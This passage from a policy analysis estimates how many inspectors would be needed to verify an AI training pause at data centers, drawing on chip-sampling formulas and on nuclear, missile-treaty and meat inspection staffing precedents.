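| Compare power draw with declared use | Electrical engineering | Continuously | Continuously, but as weak evidence | Remote analyst |
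| Look after cameras, seals and network taps | Networking, security equipment | Weekly round | Daily round | Resident inspector by day |
| Review workload records | Machine learning | Not needed | Automatic screening every day, close review every month | Remote analyst, or a specialist in a secure room on site |
| Interview staff | Investigation | Twice a year | Every quarter, including night-shift staff | Visiting investigator |
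| Respond to alarms | Security, data center operations | Rare, within an hour or so | Frequent, within minutes | On call if the site is off, on site at all hours if not |

A closed site needs almost no machine learning expertise, and most of the remaining work is ordinary security. A working site needs every skill in the table, but most of them only by day. Sites can share inspectors with the rarest skill, machine learning.

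### Counting chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report lists counting chips, examining them for tampering and auditing security as the jobs of visiting inspectors. Checking every chip would be slow, but a random sample can work nearly as well.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the size of the sample, adapted from earlier work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit:

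checks per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

N is the number of chips on the site's declared list, and M is the number that would have to be missing or altered to matter. The probability of catching at least one of these is p, and F is the number of inspection rounds a year. If M of the N chips are bad, a chip picked at random is good with probability 1 − M/N, and the chance that all n picks are good is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, the chance of missing the violation, and solving for n gives the formula.

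Suppose the largest site declares 1,475,000 chips, 10,000 of them are missing or altered, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding out in one round a year. One chip in about 148 is bad. The logarithms are −2.303 and −0.0068, and dividing the first by the second gives 339 chips. (The site's 1,475,000 are H100-equivalents, and it has fewer physical chips, but a cheat would also need fewer of them, so the ratio is about the same.)

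Sampling 339 chips would take two inspectors, working together, just over two working weeks if they spent 15 minutes on each chip. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. On that assumption, the site would lose about 0.006% of its yearly chip-hours to the sampling.

The sample size depends heavily on M, the number of missing chips that would matter. It rises to about 3,400 if M is 1,000, and to about 34,000 if M is 100. Requiring 99% certainty instead of 90% only doubles the original sample, to 677. Each site may still need few checks. A single inspectorate covering all of the world's roughly 32 million H100-equivalents would need about 7,400 checks to detect 10,000 missing from the total, or 37 at each of 200 sites.

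These checks show whether the chips on the list are present and unaltered, but not what they are computing. A company could train a forbidden model on all 1,475,000 chips, and all 339 sampled chips would still pass. In Baker's proposal, the chips would have built-in features for verifying their use, and sampling would confirm that nobody had tampered with them. Today's chips lack such features in a form that inspectors could trust, so sampling currently guards against the removal of chips more than against their misuse.

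Sampling from the list also doesn't find chips that aren't on it. Baker considers several ways to hide them: among declared servers, in rooms that supposedly hold none, in secret rooms, or by moving them from room to room during the visit. To find them, inspectors would count the chips in the server halls, compare the building with its plans, and stand at the exits while colleagues search. A visiting team therefore needs enough people to search and watch the exits at the same time.

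Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit would work, though for checks on exported chips. The operator first sends its list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample with the list, take photographs and report any discrepancies. These details matter because such visits can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men set out replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers in place of machines they had already shipped, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

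Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check identities and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test is to verify a running chip's identity using the secret key built into it. At a closed site, inspectors would have to break the seals and switch on the sampled chips to do this.

Chips also fail and need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the largest site would replace around 18 chips a day. The rate comes from only about five replacements a year, so it could easily be off by a factor of two, but a big site would still replace chips every day. Inspectors would have to log each change, or a cheat could pass off an alteration as a repair. Operators could save their repairs for the day shift, though some chips would then sit idle overnight.

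### Reading records and talking to staff

Reviewing workload records takes the scarcest skill and raises the strongest objections from companies. Inspectors may learn from the records how a company builds its models, and *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. Walking through a server hall reveals little that is secret, mostly the layout and the hardware.

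One proposed answer is to have the reviewer work only in a secure facility and send out a single bit for each judgment, compliant or not. The reviewer might then have to accept a ban on working for AI companies for some years. That would seriously deter recruits, since those companies are the obvious employers for anyone with the skills.

A finished model or a training dataset is so large that a human reviewer may find nothing that software has missed, but a plan for what a group of chips will do next month is short enough for an expert to read and question. So a small team of experts could probably cover many sites, with software doing the daily screening.

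The simplest records are the billing data that cloud companies already keep on the chips each customer used, for how long and over what network connections. Ansari rates this data as usable now, although it covers only one provider at a time and leaves out companies that run their own data centers. At a developer's own site, the inspectors would have to create equivalent records.

Interviews need no new technology, but they work only if some people are willing to talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of interviews depends on how well a violator's accomplices can lie. The operator might also keep witnesses away from inspectors, or give the secret work only to loyal staff. These are serious problems with a government program, but they may be less serious at a company, where employees can leave and talk. At least some of the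 more than 1,100 employees who asked for tools to slow AI would presumably report a secret run.

### Who has to be there at night

Most of the work doesn't need anyone on site at night. Analysts can read meters and records from elsewhere, and investigators and chip specialists can visit by day. Inspectors are needed overnight to cover the gates and alarms and to protect the monitoring equipment.

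The gates are the easiest to deal with. If the operator agrees to close its loading docks overnight, inspectors can seal them and treat any opening as an alarm. Staff still have to come and go, but a person on foot cannot carry out many servers.

Protecting the equipment is harder, because a company could alter it at night and restore it before a daytime inspector arrived. Suppose the rules keep groups of chips apart by limiting the cables between them, and a company crew reconnects the groups at ten in the evening and undoes the change by six. In eight hours the largest site could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so six nights would exceed 10^26 operations. Customers would notice if the whole site became unavailable every night, but a tenth of the chips could do the same work in about two months of nights.

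A night inspector could catch the crew moving cables, opening cabinets or bypassing a network tap, but not a change made entirely in software. So inspectors should insist on removing the cables, not just disabling them in the settings.

Cameras might do the same job. *A system overview* assumes that cameras, sensors "or even vetted guards" will need to physically protect the monitoring system for the foreseeable future. But a camera can fail or be fed a false picture. Avellar and Grunewald rate in-person inspection as highly effective and remote video as moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed. Their safeguards include placing each camera within view of another and using cameras with a built-in certificate that verifies their identity.

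They also describe a cheap substitute for a night visit. An inspector elsewhere directs one of the operator's employees through the building by live video, asking them to turn down a particular aisle, open a rack or hold up a code. This would be good enough for checking a camera that has lost power, but less so for a suspected violation, because the person filming works for the company under suspicion.

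False alarms strengthen the case for having someone on site. A mismatch in the data could come from cheating, a faulty component or a bug in the checking software. One critic of the draft on network taps argued that a patient cheat could keep violations within the usual range of errors until inspectors learned to ignore them. The draft acknowledges the problem and calls for both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies. An inspector who reaches the rack within minutes can see whether someone has just opened it, but that evidence may be gone by morning.

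A closed site probably needs an inspector on call nearby, plus cameras, meters and seals. A working site needs someone inside at every hour, at least until the monitoring equipment has proved reliable. That person needs to know security and the basics of data center operations, and can phone a networking or chip specialist when needed. The company may also insist that inspectors work in pairs and watch each other, as the draft on network taps suggests, which would double the number of inspectors on site at night.

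### How far equipment can stand in for people

The international inspectorates that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied rely heavily on remote monitoring, which is good precedent for replacing inspectors with equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Without its cameras and seals, it would need far more people to watch those facilities.

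For a closed data center, the comparison with nuclear inspections works well. The chips stay in place like nuclear material in storage, and inspectors need to know whether anyone has moved them or turned them on. Cameras, seals and meters can detect either, and all three are available now. Avellar and Grunewald found that the cameras built for nuclear inspectors are not on sale, but identified a commercial model that looked suitable.

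A working data center needs equipment that can tell what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others:

- **Features built into the chips**, which would log what the chips do for later analysis.
- **Network taps**, with software to check the copied traffic against what the operator declared.
- **Sensors outside the chips**, such as power meters, which would estimate how much computing the site did in total. Trusted computers would then rerun some of the declared work to see whether it added up.
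- **Whistleblower programs.**
- **Interviews with staff.**
- **Intelligence gathering by governments.**

Only the last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that it will probably be possible to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. Engineers have yet to design suitable taps or confirm that existing ones would do. Nobody has software that can confirm from a cluster's traffic that the cluster did only the declared work. Tamper-proof cabinets and trusted computers for the reruns are also missing.

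Network taps are perhaps the most useful of these for a pause, because technicians could add them to existing sites. *A system overview* describes a design in which a splitter in an optical cable sends a copy of the light to a small device, which converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to load the matching traffic into a secure computer on site, which reports only whether the traffic complies.

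Stock exchanges and security teams already use network taps, but not against an operator with the resources of a state. The taps would be easier to install at a site that only runs models for customers, because they could go on the slower links around groups of a few hundred chips. Monitoring training would mean tapping the fastest links in the building or watching the whole cluster as one unit.

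Meters inside the chips are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software.

The estimates are pessimistic partly because most of this literature assumes that the cheat is a powerful government. *A system overview* points out that a cheat who needs to stay hidden is easier to deter than one who doesn't care, because a single detection is enough. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. A company that has made a public promise has a lot to lose, and it can't call on an intelligence agency to defeat the cameras. Ansari likewise argues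 that monitoring hardware should make tampering evident but doesn't have to make it impossible. So for a pause by American companies, imperfect tools such as billing records, random reruns and cable checks could be worth using well before they would satisfy a rival state.

The number of inspectors could also fall over time. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts heavy staffing while inspectors first confirm a site's hardware, then only occasional visits to approve repairs, make random checks or follow up suspicions. That seems right for a closed site, but at a large working site, where the operator may be replacing a dozen or more chips a day, approving repairs would keep inspectors there all day. Night staffing could end once the cameras and taps had run long enough for inspectors to learn how often they fail and what a false alarm looks like.

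## How are inspectors staffed at nuclear plants, missile factories and slaughterhouses?

Few inspection programs keep a person on site at every hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not do so at power reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does so at very few of the facilities it covers. American inspectors were present around the clock at one Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and US meat inspectors are present whenever a slaughter line is moving. Inspectors who are always present have a narrow task, such as watching a gate, guarding against the removal of plutonium or examining carcasses.

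| Program | Inspectors per site | When someone is there | What they watch | What helps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, power reactors | 2, or 3 at a plant with three reactors | Weekdays, plus at least 50 off-hours a year | The safety of the whole plant | The plant's own instruments and logs |
| Missile treaty, Votkinsk | Up to 30 | Every hour for 13 years | Vehicles big enough to carry a missile | Cameras, measuring equipment, an X-ray scanner |
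| IAEA, most facilities | None based there | A little over two visits a year | Declared nuclear material | Cameras and seals |
| IAEA, Rokkasho | A rotating team, probably 2 to 5 at a time at most | Every hour while the plant processes fuel | Plutonium | Built-in detectors, cameras, a laboratory on site |
| US hog slaughter | Up to 7 on a line, each shift | Every hour the line runs | Each animal | Mostly eyes and hands |

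### Two residents at a nuclear plant

Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, a plant with one or two reactors gets two resident inspectors and a plant with three gets three. They work ordinary weekdays. At least one of them, or a qualified stand-in, should be on site each weekday, with no gap longer than three working days in a row. Eight hours on each of about 250 working days comes to about 2,000 hours, or 23% of the hours in a year.

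The NRC requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each nuclear plant site during nights, weekends and holidays, in visits of several hours each. Inspectors from the regional office can make some of these visits. The minimum covers less than 1% of the roughly 5,760 hours a year that fall outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days. The visits matter more than that share suggests, because inspectors vary the timing and NRC regulations forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

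Most of a resident inspector's routine would transfer easily to a data center. Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), residents walk through the control room looking for alarms and odd readings, talk to the operators, read the logs several times a week and sit in on planning meetings. They also tour the plant, looking for unauthorized modifications, signs of tampering and exhausted staff. If an issue takes more than about half an hour, they open a formal inspection. At a data center, a resident could read the log of replaced chips, inspect the cabling and sit in on the meeting where managers schedule next week's large jobs.

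Specialists from the regional offices do the in-depth inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning. The NRC sets a minimum inspection program for every plant and counts the hours. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026) gives totals of 2,165 hours per site in 2000 and 2,018 before this year's changes, about what one full-time employee is paid for in a year. These totals exclude the time resident inspectors spend keeping up with the plant.

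Resident inspectors are a small part of the NRC's staff. The agency budgeted for 1,380 full-time employees on operating reactors in fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. That is roughly 25 people for each of the country's about 54 nuclear plants. Many of them work on licensing or research, which an inspectorate for an AI pause would need less of, but counting only the resident inspectors would still badly understate the staff required.

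### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed cutting the minimum inspection program by 38% in February 2026, to 1,245 hours a year. Reactor safety inspections would fall from 1,145 hours to 797, security from 287 to 149, and emergency preparedness from 144 to 63. The security figures came from a separate proposal.

The commissioners approved King's plan on March 25 with some changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but made it smaller and set it for every three years. They also moved the new 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every third year, or about 58 hours a year, according to NRC slides. The final total is therefore probably somewhat below 1,245.

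The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes resident inspectors as the agency's "essential eyes and ears", and they will take over some work from the visiting teams. The agency chose to keep them despite orders to shrink its inspections, which is decent evidence for the value of people who know a site.

King justifies the cut by the industry's record. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have run at about half their earlier rate since 2020. But King also concedes that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes an NRC employee with the same worry, who said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Even if King is right about reactors,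 the same argument could not initially justify fewer inspections at AI data centers, because the NRC had 25 years of data from one consistent program and an AI inspectorate would begin with none.

The NRC has also had difficulty keeping these posts filled. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing that year, an improvement on earlier years. The government shutdown that began in October 2025 left some required inspections unfinished, even though residents keep working through a shutdown. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026 the agency hired 72 people and lost 357, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). A developer could see a budget dispute coming weeks ahead, so a pause would need inspectors whose work continues through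 a shutdown.

### How well surprise visits would work at a data center

The NRC can leave a plant without inspectors at night because faults there tend to last. A corroded pipe or a wrongly set valve will still be there when inspectors return, and an emergency shutdown is hard to hide. The operator also has strong reasons to avoid an accident. So NRC inspectors check whatever poses the greatest risk instead of sampling at random. This makes sense for a careless operator, but a cheating one could learn the inspectors' priorities and work around them.

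Suppose inspectors at a data center made 12 surprise night visits a year, roughly the NRC minimum if each lasts four hours. The previous section's rewiring crew would need six nights at the largest site to exceed 10^26 operations. If the 12 visits fall on random nights, the chance that at least one of them coincides with one of those six is:

1 − (1 − 12/365)^6 ≈ 18%

A crew using a tenth of the chips would need about 60 nights, and the same 12 visits would have an 87% chance of falling on at least one of them. For a 90% chance of overlapping with the six-night version, inspectors would have to visit on about 116 nights, nearly one in three.

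These figures are optimistic for a campus of eight buildings because they depend on the inspector reaching the right cables before anyone can put them back. Still, random visits look like a reasonable defense against slow cheating, but not against fast cheating. They might be a sensible way to phase out a night post once the cameras have proved reliable.

The NRC's inspection coverage is thinnest at some of its most sensitive sites. Category 1 fuel facilities handle enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and one with a single resident inspector may go ten working days in a row without an inspector, according to the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). The limit was six days until June 2025. The plants rely mainly on their own armed guards and strict accounting to keep the uranium secure. The largest AI site could complete several 10^26-operation runs in a two-week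 gap.

The rotation rules are worth copying, because an inspector who spends years beside the same managers may come to see things their way. An NRC resident can stay at one site for at most ten years. At fuel facilities the limit was seven years until this June, and residents there must also spend at least a week a year inspecting somewhere else. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague instead limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this already drives experienced people out. An AI inspectorate would do better to limit time at a site than total time in the job, since it will struggle to find people with the right skills.

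### Thirty people at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles and let each superpower watch the gates of one of the other's factories. In the summer of 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the Hercules plant, which made the American Pershing II. The Americans chose to watch the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant near the Urals, which made the Soviet SS-20 (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). Votkinsk was closed to foreigners at the time.

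The treaty allowed each side up to thirty inspectors on site at once. Thirty people on forty-hour weeks work 1,200 hours a week, enough to staff about seven posts around the clock at 168 hours each. Fewer than seven must have been on watch at any moment, because the thirty included managers, interpreters and technicians. More people were needed to replace those who went home on leave.

The Soviet team in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile and could let the rest go. The Americans at Votkinsk did the same for trucks and rail cars.

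Inspections at Votkinsk were complicated because the factory still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and one of its stages looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20. Inspectors couldn't tell which missile was in a canister by measuring it, so the treaty let them have a few canisters opened each year, and the United States installed an X-ray scanner for rail cars. The scanner went into service only in 1990, well over a year after the inspectors arrived, following a dispute with the Soviet side over how to use it.

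A working data center has the same problem in a worse form, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips. No equivalent of the X-ray scanner exists yet. The experience at Votkinsk suggests that inspectors can usefully start before such equipment is ready, and that the inspecting side should get its equipment rights in writing. The later START treaty set out these rights at length. The US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, an annex to that treaty, lists what each side could install at a monitored factory, including television cameras, and gives each side the right to keep spare parts there.

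Votkinsk is only a partial model for watching chips leave a data center. Inspectors there could ignore most traffic because an SS-20 is about as long as a bus. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van, so inspectors at a data center couldn't rule out most delivery vehicles by size. But while a single missile mattered at Votkinsk, a cheat would have to get hundreds of servers past the gate to make a difference, so checking a random share of the vans would probably be enough.

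Baker finds no known major failure in the INF system or in the others that the two countries later built on it. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The inspectors at Votkinsk had been watching for a different kind of missile and had stopped monitoring under the treaty in 2001, so the treaty's end doesn't count against them. It does show that a guard at one factory can reveal little about a weapon made at another.

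### The IAEA's visits, and the plant it never leaves

The IAEA covers its 1,300 or more facilities mainly with visits, cameras and seals. Its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, caps inspections in person-days, where a person-day is up to eight hours of one inspector's time. The cap for reactors averages 50 person-days a year, which is at most 400 hours, or less than 5% of the year. The NRC's two resident inspectors are on site far more than that, but the two agencies inspect reactors for different purposes. The IAEA only needs to know that the fuel is still where the operator said it was, and cameras and seals on a spent fuel pool can confirm that for months at a time.

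A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because it dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium, which then flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Measurement errors at such plants run to about 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kilograms a year, so bookkeeping alone could miss enough plutonium for ten bombs.

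For this reason IAEA and Japanese government inspectors are on duty day and night when the plant is processing fuel, as it did in test runs from 2006. The standard agreement also allows far more inspection at plants that handle plutonium. The cap for each one is:

person-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's yearly throughput or its inventory, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. With a throughput of 8,000 kilograms, the cap is about 2,680 person-days, or 21,500 hours. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is enough to keep about 2.5 IAEA inspectors on duty at all times. If the plutonium in the spent fuel in the plant's pools counts toward the inventory, the cap nearly doubles. So even at a plant that could make a thousand bombs' worth of plutonium a year, the rules allow for roughly two to five IAEA inspectors at a time.

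This is possible only because engineers built cameras, radiation detectors and tank monitors into Rokkasho during construction, and because the inspectors have a laboratory on site to analyze samples. AI data centers have nothing comparable, and most of the large ones are already running. Adding network taps to them now would be slower than building them in from the start and would leave more gaps.

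In other respects Rokkasho is the closest match to a working data center. It is a large industrial site with a lawful purpose that runs through the night, and the forbidden act would use a small share of the total. That share is larger at a data center, where a 32,000-chip run would take about 2% of the largest site, twenty times the fraction that matters at Rokkasho. But inspectors can weigh and sample plutonium, while no instrument yet measures how many chip-hours went into training.

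The IAEA's worst failures involved undeclared facilities. Baker describes how its older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed them. Iraq came close to developing a weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. For a pause on AI training, the equivalent would be an undeclared cluster, which posting more inspectors at known sites would not help find.

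### No inspector, no slaughter

American law forbids plants to slaughter cattle, hogs or sheep for sale unless a government inspector examines the animals before and after slaughter. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. Inspection is lighter at plants that only process meat, where an inspector visits at least once per shift and so can cover several plants in a day.

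On a traditional hog line, up to seven inspectors stand at fixed stations and check the heads, organs and carcasses. The line runs at up to 1,106 hogs an hour, which gives each inspector a little over three seconds per animal. Covering two shifts takes fourteen inspectors plus a veterinarian, not counting cover for illness and vacation. These plants rarely need inspectors around the clock, because many of them slaughter for two shifts and clean during the third, while a data center operates through all three.

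Slaughterhouse inspection is the more useful model for an AI pause because the company loses money when inspectors are absent. The line stops without meat inspectors, whereas a reactor keeps running if its NRC resident inspector is away for three days. Meat plants therefore have a strong incentive to let inspectors in and to complain about shortages. When budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home in 2013, Congress quickly found $55 million to keep them at work.

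A similar rule for data centers could require the operator to power down the chips, or at least the fast links between them, whenever no inspector is on duty. This would remove any incentive to obstruct inspectors, but a missed shift would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with training. A fairer version might apply only when the operator caused the absence.

Meat inspection also shows the limits of on-site observation. In 1992 and 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. Government inspectors check every carcass by sight, touch and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture responded by requiring plants to identify the steps where contamination could occur, control them and keep records that inspectors could check. It also required laboratory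 tests and kept the inspectors on the line.

Someone standing in a server hall can't see a training run either, and the department's approach resembles the mix of inspectors, records and tests described in the previous section.

### Giving the night inspector a narrow job

Inspectors stay all night at sites where a few unwatched hours could allow damage that no later visit would reveal, such as the removal of a missile from a factory or plutonium from a plant. The same applies to data centers, but only while they are operating.

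Night inspectors would still need a job they can do by looking. At Votkinsk and on the hog line, inspectors knew exactly what to look at and had the authority to stop it. Night inspectors could check cables, network taps and doors this way, but they could not tell by looking whether anyone is training a model. An operator could help by putting the links between groups in a few rooms, so the inspector has fewer places to watch.

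## How many inspectors would continuous coverage take?

Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five employees. Keeping three on duty at each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would therefore take about 1,485 inspectors. Supervisors, specialists, analysts and trainees would bring the total to roughly 2,100. If the developers switched the sites off, about 200 resident inspectors could do most of the on-site work. Nobody has published a staffing plan to check these totals against, but jails, dispatch centers and missile inspectors have had to calculate staffing the same way.

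### Why one post takes five people

A week has 168 hours, so four people working forty hours each can't quite cover one post, even if none of them takes a day off. The number of people needed per post, called the relief factor, is the 8,760 hours in a year divided by the hours one employee spends on duty in a year.

Jails need to know how many people it takes to cover a post because they can't leave one empty. *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails* (Liebert and Miller, 2001), a guide for the US Justice Department, starts from a contract of 2,086 hours a year and subtracts the time an employee is away. In one sample job, an employee is away for 111 hours of vacation, 179 of time off in place of overtime pay, 59 of sickness, 24 of training and 6 of personal leave, which leaves 1,707. The five sample jobs range from 1,707 to 1,782 hours, so a post staffed around the clock takes between 5.1 and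 4.9 people. The guide's worked example uses 1,752 hours, which gives exactly five.

Data center inspectors would probably spend fewer hours on watch than jail officers. The jail samples include 24 to 40 hours of training a year, while an inspector who has to keep up with new chips and network equipment might need four weeks. That would cut annual hours on watch from 1,750 to about 1,600 and raise the relief factor to 5.5. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1,481 hours of direct work a year for the agency's own staff, after leave, training and general administration. That implies 5.9 people a post, which is probably the upper limit because an inspector can do some of the paperwork at the post on a quiet night.

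Handovers add a little to the staffing requirement. If the outgoing and incoming inspectors overlap for 15 minutes at each of three daily shift changes, the post needs another 274 staff hours a year, or 0.16 of an employee. Half-hour overlaps double that. Twelve-hour shifts need only two handovers a day. The Soviet inspectors in Utah worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but few people are alert at the end of such a shift.

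Vacancies matter more. Liebert and Miller warn that relief factors often leave out long illnesses, family leave and the time it takes to fill a job. If one job in ten is empty, an inspectorate needs to budget for 5.6 jobs to keep five people working. APCO International's *Estimate Staffing For Coverage Positions*, a worksheet for emergency dispatch centers, makes a similar allowance. It divides the hours of coverage by the hours each employee is available, then adjusts for turnover. The worksheet applies to desks that must be staffed however few calls come in, and a night post at a data center would be that kind of job.

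Five is therefore a reasonable but slightly low working figure. The totals below use it, and a figure of 5.5 would raise them by 10%.

### Three ways to staff a working site

The leanest design keeps one inspector on site at all hours, backed up by cameras, seals and off-site analysts. The inspector answers alarms, makes rounds of the cables and network taps, and logs replaced chips. An average-sized site, with about 160,000 H100-equivalents, would have roughly two chip failures a day, so logging replacements would take little time. Scher and Thiergart rate continuous monitoring of a data center's gates and perimeter as highly feasible within two years. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them.

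Keeping one inspector on site at all times takes five people, but coverage can still lapse. While the inspector checks an alarm at one end of the building, no other inspector can watch the other end, and an operator could set off the alarm on purpose for this reason. A half-hour meal break on each of the three shifts also leaves the site uncovered for 90 minutes a day, unless the inspector eats at the desk.

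Adding two posts fixes most of this. One person watches the gate, another monitors the camera feeds and tap alerts from a control room, and a roving technician checks cables and racks. They can cover for each other at meals, and the technician can investigate an alarm without leaving the screens unattended. Staffing all three posts around the clock takes 15 people.

A six-post design has two people at the gates, one in the control room, two rovers who work as a pair, and a duty officer who deals with the operator and decides whether a discrepancy is serious. Staffing it around the clock takes 30 people, the number of Americans the missile treaty allowed at Votkinsk.

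At first, though, the Americans at Votkinsk had fewer people on watch. In July 1988 each shift apparently had only four, a duty officer and three inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The team then had about 24 members, or six for each person on duty. By 1991 it had grown to 30, and everyone took turns on watch, including the nurse. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she described sitting 12-hour shifts several times a week. If everyone sat two shifts a week, about four people were on watch at a time, and if they sat three, about six were.

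The Americans lived beside the factory. For the first 16 months, two colonels alternated as team chief every three or four weeks, so filling that one job took two people. Most American data centers are close enough to a town for inspectors to live at home and work ordinary shifts.

Large campuses need more rovers. Abilene has about eight buildings, and one rover could hardly monitor the cabling in all of them. If each rover, or pair of rovers, can cover four neighboring buildings, the number of rovers doubles while the gate and control room posts stay the same.

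The developer or the inspectorate may also want inspectors to work in pairs, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. The cheaper version would pair only the roving inspectors, since they are the ones near the equipment.

| Design | Up to four buildings | Eight buildings | Up to four buildings, rovers in pairs | Eight buildings, rovers in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One duty inspector | 1 post, 5 people | 2 posts, 10 people | 2 posts, 10 people | 4 posts, 20 people |
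| Three posts | 3 posts, 15 people | 4 posts, 20 people | 4 posts, 20 people | 6 posts, 30 people |
| Six posts | 6 posts, 30 people | 8 posts, 40 people | 6 posts, 30 people | 8 posts, 40 people |

At a campus of eight buildings, a pair rule quadruples the staff needed for the lean design. The six-post design needs only a third more people because its rovers already work together. Extending the rule to every post would double the figures in the first column, to 10, 30 and 60 people.

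### The people who are not on watch

Liebert and Miller advise against assigning supervisors to a post, because they need to be free to move around and respond to problems. A normal ratio would be one supervisor for every ten inspectors on the rota.

A visiting team of six specialists that spends one working week per quarter at a site, sampling chips and checking the layout, would work 960 hours a year there. Two investigators who interview staff for three days a quarter would add about 190 hours. Travel and report writing would bring the total close to one full-time job per site.

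If one analyst can follow the meters and alarms from 20 sites, 99 sites need five remote desks. Staffing those desks around the clock takes 25 people, five per desk. Another 25 people with machine learning skills could review the workload records, one for every four sites.

If 15% of inspectors leave each year and replacing each one takes eight months of vetting and training, the inspectorate needs about one trainee for every ten inspectors.

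Managers, lawyers, equipment buyers and personnel staff might add another 10% to all of this. With three posts at each of 99 sites, the count goes as follows:

1. Inspectors on the rota: 99 × 3 × 5 = 1,485.
2. Supervisors and trainees, at 10% each: about 300.
3. Visiting specialists: 99.
4. Analysts: 50.
5. Management and support, at 10% of the 1,930 or so above: about 190.

The total is roughly 2,120, or 21 people per site.

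Looking for undeclared data centers would take few people by comparison. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, since a hidden data center could draw on a smelter's power supply. They also point out that anyone inside a large data center will recognize it immediately, so the visits can be short. A team of four that spent three working days on each suspected site, including travel, could check about 70 a year. Twenty people could check about 350, though choosing which sites to visit would be harder than staffing the visits.

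### Totals by number of sites

The first figure in each cell is the number of inspectors who cover the site, and the figure in parentheses also includes everyone else. The column for two residents assumes they work weekdays, as the NRC's resident inspectors do. This arrangement suits a site that is switched off, where the two can take turns on call at night.

| Sites covered | Two residents, no night post | One post | Three posts | Six posts |
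|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (above 1 GW) | 4 (15) | 10 (20) | 30 (50) | 60 (90) |
| 50 (above 100 MW) | 100 (210) | 250 (410) | 750 (1,070) | 1,500 (2,060) |
| 99 (Epoch AI's list) | 198 (420) | 495 (820) | 1,485 (2,120) | 2,970 (4,080) |
| 200 (low estimate for the world) | 400 (860) | 1,000 (1,650) | 3,000 (4,290) | 6,000 (8,250) |
| 350 (high estimate for the world) | 700 (1,500) | 1,750 (2,890) | 5,250 (7,510) | 10,500 (14,440) |

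The row for 99 sites overstates what a program would need on its first day, because some of those sites are still under construction. The row for two sites is probably too low, since sites that large are likely to need extra rovers. Even a two-site program needs one remote desk, which takes five people no matter how few sites it serves.

The next table starts from three posts at 99 sites, which takes 1,485 inspectors, and changes one assumption at a time.

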